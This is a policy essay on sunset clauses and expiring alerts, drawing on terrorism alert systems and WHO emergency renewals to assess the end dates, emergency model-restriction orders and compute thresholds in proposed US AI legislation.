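If a report costs $50,000 a year and has a 10% chance of being useful, keeping it wastes an average of $45,000 a year. Ending it therefore makes sense if losing a useful report would cost less than $450,000 a year. By this measure, ending the report on California's elk would probably make sense, but ending a yearly assessment of terrorists' use of AI probably wouldn't, because missing a single serious threat could cost far more.

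The balance can differ for a coercive power. A needless detention power can take away innocent people's freedom, so W is large, and automatic expiry may be right even if the power has a fair chance of being useful. The balance for the cyber law is closer to that for the report on terrorism. Renewing the law for too long might preserve some outdated provisions, but letting it lapse can stop warnings from reaching people who need them.

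### Alerts that end on a set date

In March 2002 the United States introduced a five-colour terrorism alert with no end date, running from green for low risk to red for severe. The national level moved between yellow and orange a few times in the early years but never fell to blue or green. From August 2006 it stayed at yellow for the country and orange for air travel until the government scrapped the system in 2011. Officials took little personal risk by leaving the level alone, but would have been blamed for any attack that followed if they had lowered it. Travellers heard the same warning for years and could do nothing useful with it.

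Under the replacement system, each alert describes a particular threat and now expires on a stated date unless officials extend it based on new information. They no longer have to announce that the danger has passed to end an alert. This achieved the change's main purpose, which was to eliminate stale warnings.

However, the Department of Homeland Security issued no alerts in the new system's first ten years. In December 2015 it added a milder notice, the bulletin, which also had an end date. For the next three years it usually issued a new bulletin when the old one expired, so the public was again under an almost continuous warning. The bulletins were still better than a colour-coded warning level, because officials had to write each one afresh and could describe how the threat had changed.

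WHO's temporary recommendations also expire. The director-general can extend them for up to three months at a time after consulting the expert committee, so the committee must review the evidence about four times a year. For Covid-19, it met 15 times before the emergency ended in May 2023. As with the EU's incident reports, an event starts a temporary schedule of reviews, which suits any risk of unknown duration.

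WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations in 2025, after more than 40 committee meetings. Polio was still spreading, so these renewals weren't necessarily mistakes. The three-month limit has kept the facts behind the warning current, but a government that has heard for 11 years that polio is an emergency may treat the next renewal as routine.

### End dates in the American AI bills

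If the AI terrorism bill before the U.S. Congress became law on 1 December 2026, its last yearly report would be due on 1 December 2032. That report would have to cover incidents in 2031, so no report would have to cover incidents in 2032. The bill doesn't require anyone to judge whether the reports should continue or set criteria for deciding.

The bill's end date may still be useful, since it will prevent the report from continuing for decades after people stop reading it. But AI changes quickly, and the report's contents may be out of date well before the six-year duty ends. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to review the reports after the fourth one and recommend whether to keep, change or drop them, which would leave lawmakers about two years to act.

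The FRONTIER Act would use much shorter limits for its strongest power. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the House text sets it out, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk:

1. The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. It would lapse after 45 days at most.
2. While that order was in force, the secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This would require a written finding that gave the facts and the main reasons.
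3. The secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each would need a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

A restriction could therefore last at most 135 days before the secretary had to re-examine the evidence and justify continuing it. That review is a much stronger test than changing a date in a spending bill. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed. A developer could apply to have an order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. Congress would receive every order within three days, and a developer could challenge a final order or a renewal in court.

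Provisional orders would get less scrutiny. The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. A provisional order as short as the 19-day restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 could lapse without the public seeing the reasons for it, although congressional committees would see them.

Worse, if officials missed a deadline and let an order lapse, they might be unable to restore it even if the danger remained the same. The secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional one was in force, and could not issue a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts were materially different. The bill also makes this procedure the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

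The timetable makes such a mistake plausible. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide the case. If both took all the time allowed, the secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order. The bill rightly prevents officials from issuing one provisional order after another to avoid making a full finding. But Congress could allow one short extension, of perhaps ten days, if the secretary certified that the danger continued and explained the delay.

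The emergency orders would expire, but the Act itself apparently would not. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* mentions no end date for the law as a whole, and the section that overrides state AI laws contains none. This differs from an earlier draft by the same sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would end several of its main provisions three years after it becomes law. These include developers' duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, the independent audits, the federal testing centre's legal basis and the ban on state laws about developing AI models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions only the end date for the ban on state laws, so anyone relying on it would miss the others.

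The draft comes closer than the terrorism bill to requiring a real review. Every January from 2028, the director of the testing centre would have to report to Congress on recent developments, recommend changes to the definitions of the models and developers covered, and identify gaps in the centre's powers. The director would first have to consult academics, companies and others. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, Congress would have received two of these reports at least a year before the main provisions ended.

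The first report would have little evidence to draw on, because developers' safety frameworks and audits would also not be due until January 2028. The director would also have a stake in the answer, because the centre would be up for renewal. An outside reviewer, such as the Government Accountability Office, would be better placed to recommend closing the centre.

Having the provisions expire together has a political advantage because it gives both sides a reason to negotiate a renewal. AI companies would want to keep the ban on state laws, and supporters of regulation would want to keep the audits. If negotiations failed, the states could regulate AI development again, and the country would not be left without any rules. The FRONTIER Act drops this arrangement. Its federal duties would be less likely to lapse by accident, but Congress would have no fixed date to review whether they adequately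 replaced the state laws.

Three years is still too long to leave a compute threshold unchanged. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the computing needed to match a given model would fall 216-fold before the draft's provisions expired. The yearly recommendations would do more than the end date to keep the threshold current, but Congress would have to act on them.

### What makes lawmakers review a rule properly

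Supporters of sunset clauses argue that lawmakers rarely reopen permanent rules, even outdated ones. The British detention limit and the American phone records programme support this argument, because in both cases an approaching end date helped critics win changes. Opponents answer that most renewals are routine and that some useful rules lapse by accident. Britain's long-lived temporary terrorism law and the repeated lapses of the American cyber law support this argument equally well. The cases differ too much to prove which features caused the better reviews, but some features recur.

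Naming a reviewer who doesn't run the programme helps. The Texas commission's staff and the overseer of Britain's 2010 review could recommend ending what they reviewed without abolishing their own jobs. Independence isn't enough, as Australia's monitor discovered, but an independent reviewer at least puts a recommendation on record, and lawmakers who ignore it have to explain why.

The reviewer also has to report early enough for lawmakers to act on the findings. Lawmakers who receive a study a few weeks before the deadline can do little except extend it. A year would give them time to hold hearings and write an amendment. If they need longer, one short extension to finish a review, like the British one in 2010, is easier to defend than repeated extensions with no review under way.

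Written criteria make a review's result harder to dismiss. The Pentagon's failed attempts to drop reports show that lawmakers change little without specific reasons. For an AI assessment, the reviewer could ask how many readers used it, whether its forecasts were right, and whether it contained anything that other reports didn't. For a trigger, the reviewer would need a record of misses and false alarms.

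Finally, the law can set a sensible default in case lawmakers do nothing. When Britain's 28-day limit expired, the limit returned to 14 days and the police kept the power to detain suspects. Congress could likewise make the duty to assess AI permanent and let only the threshold expire. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations could last for one year and then fall automatically to a sixth of that unless officials reviewed the evidence and set a different figure. Companies that thought the lower threshold would burden harmless models would have a strong reason to demand the review, and assessments would continue during the dispute.
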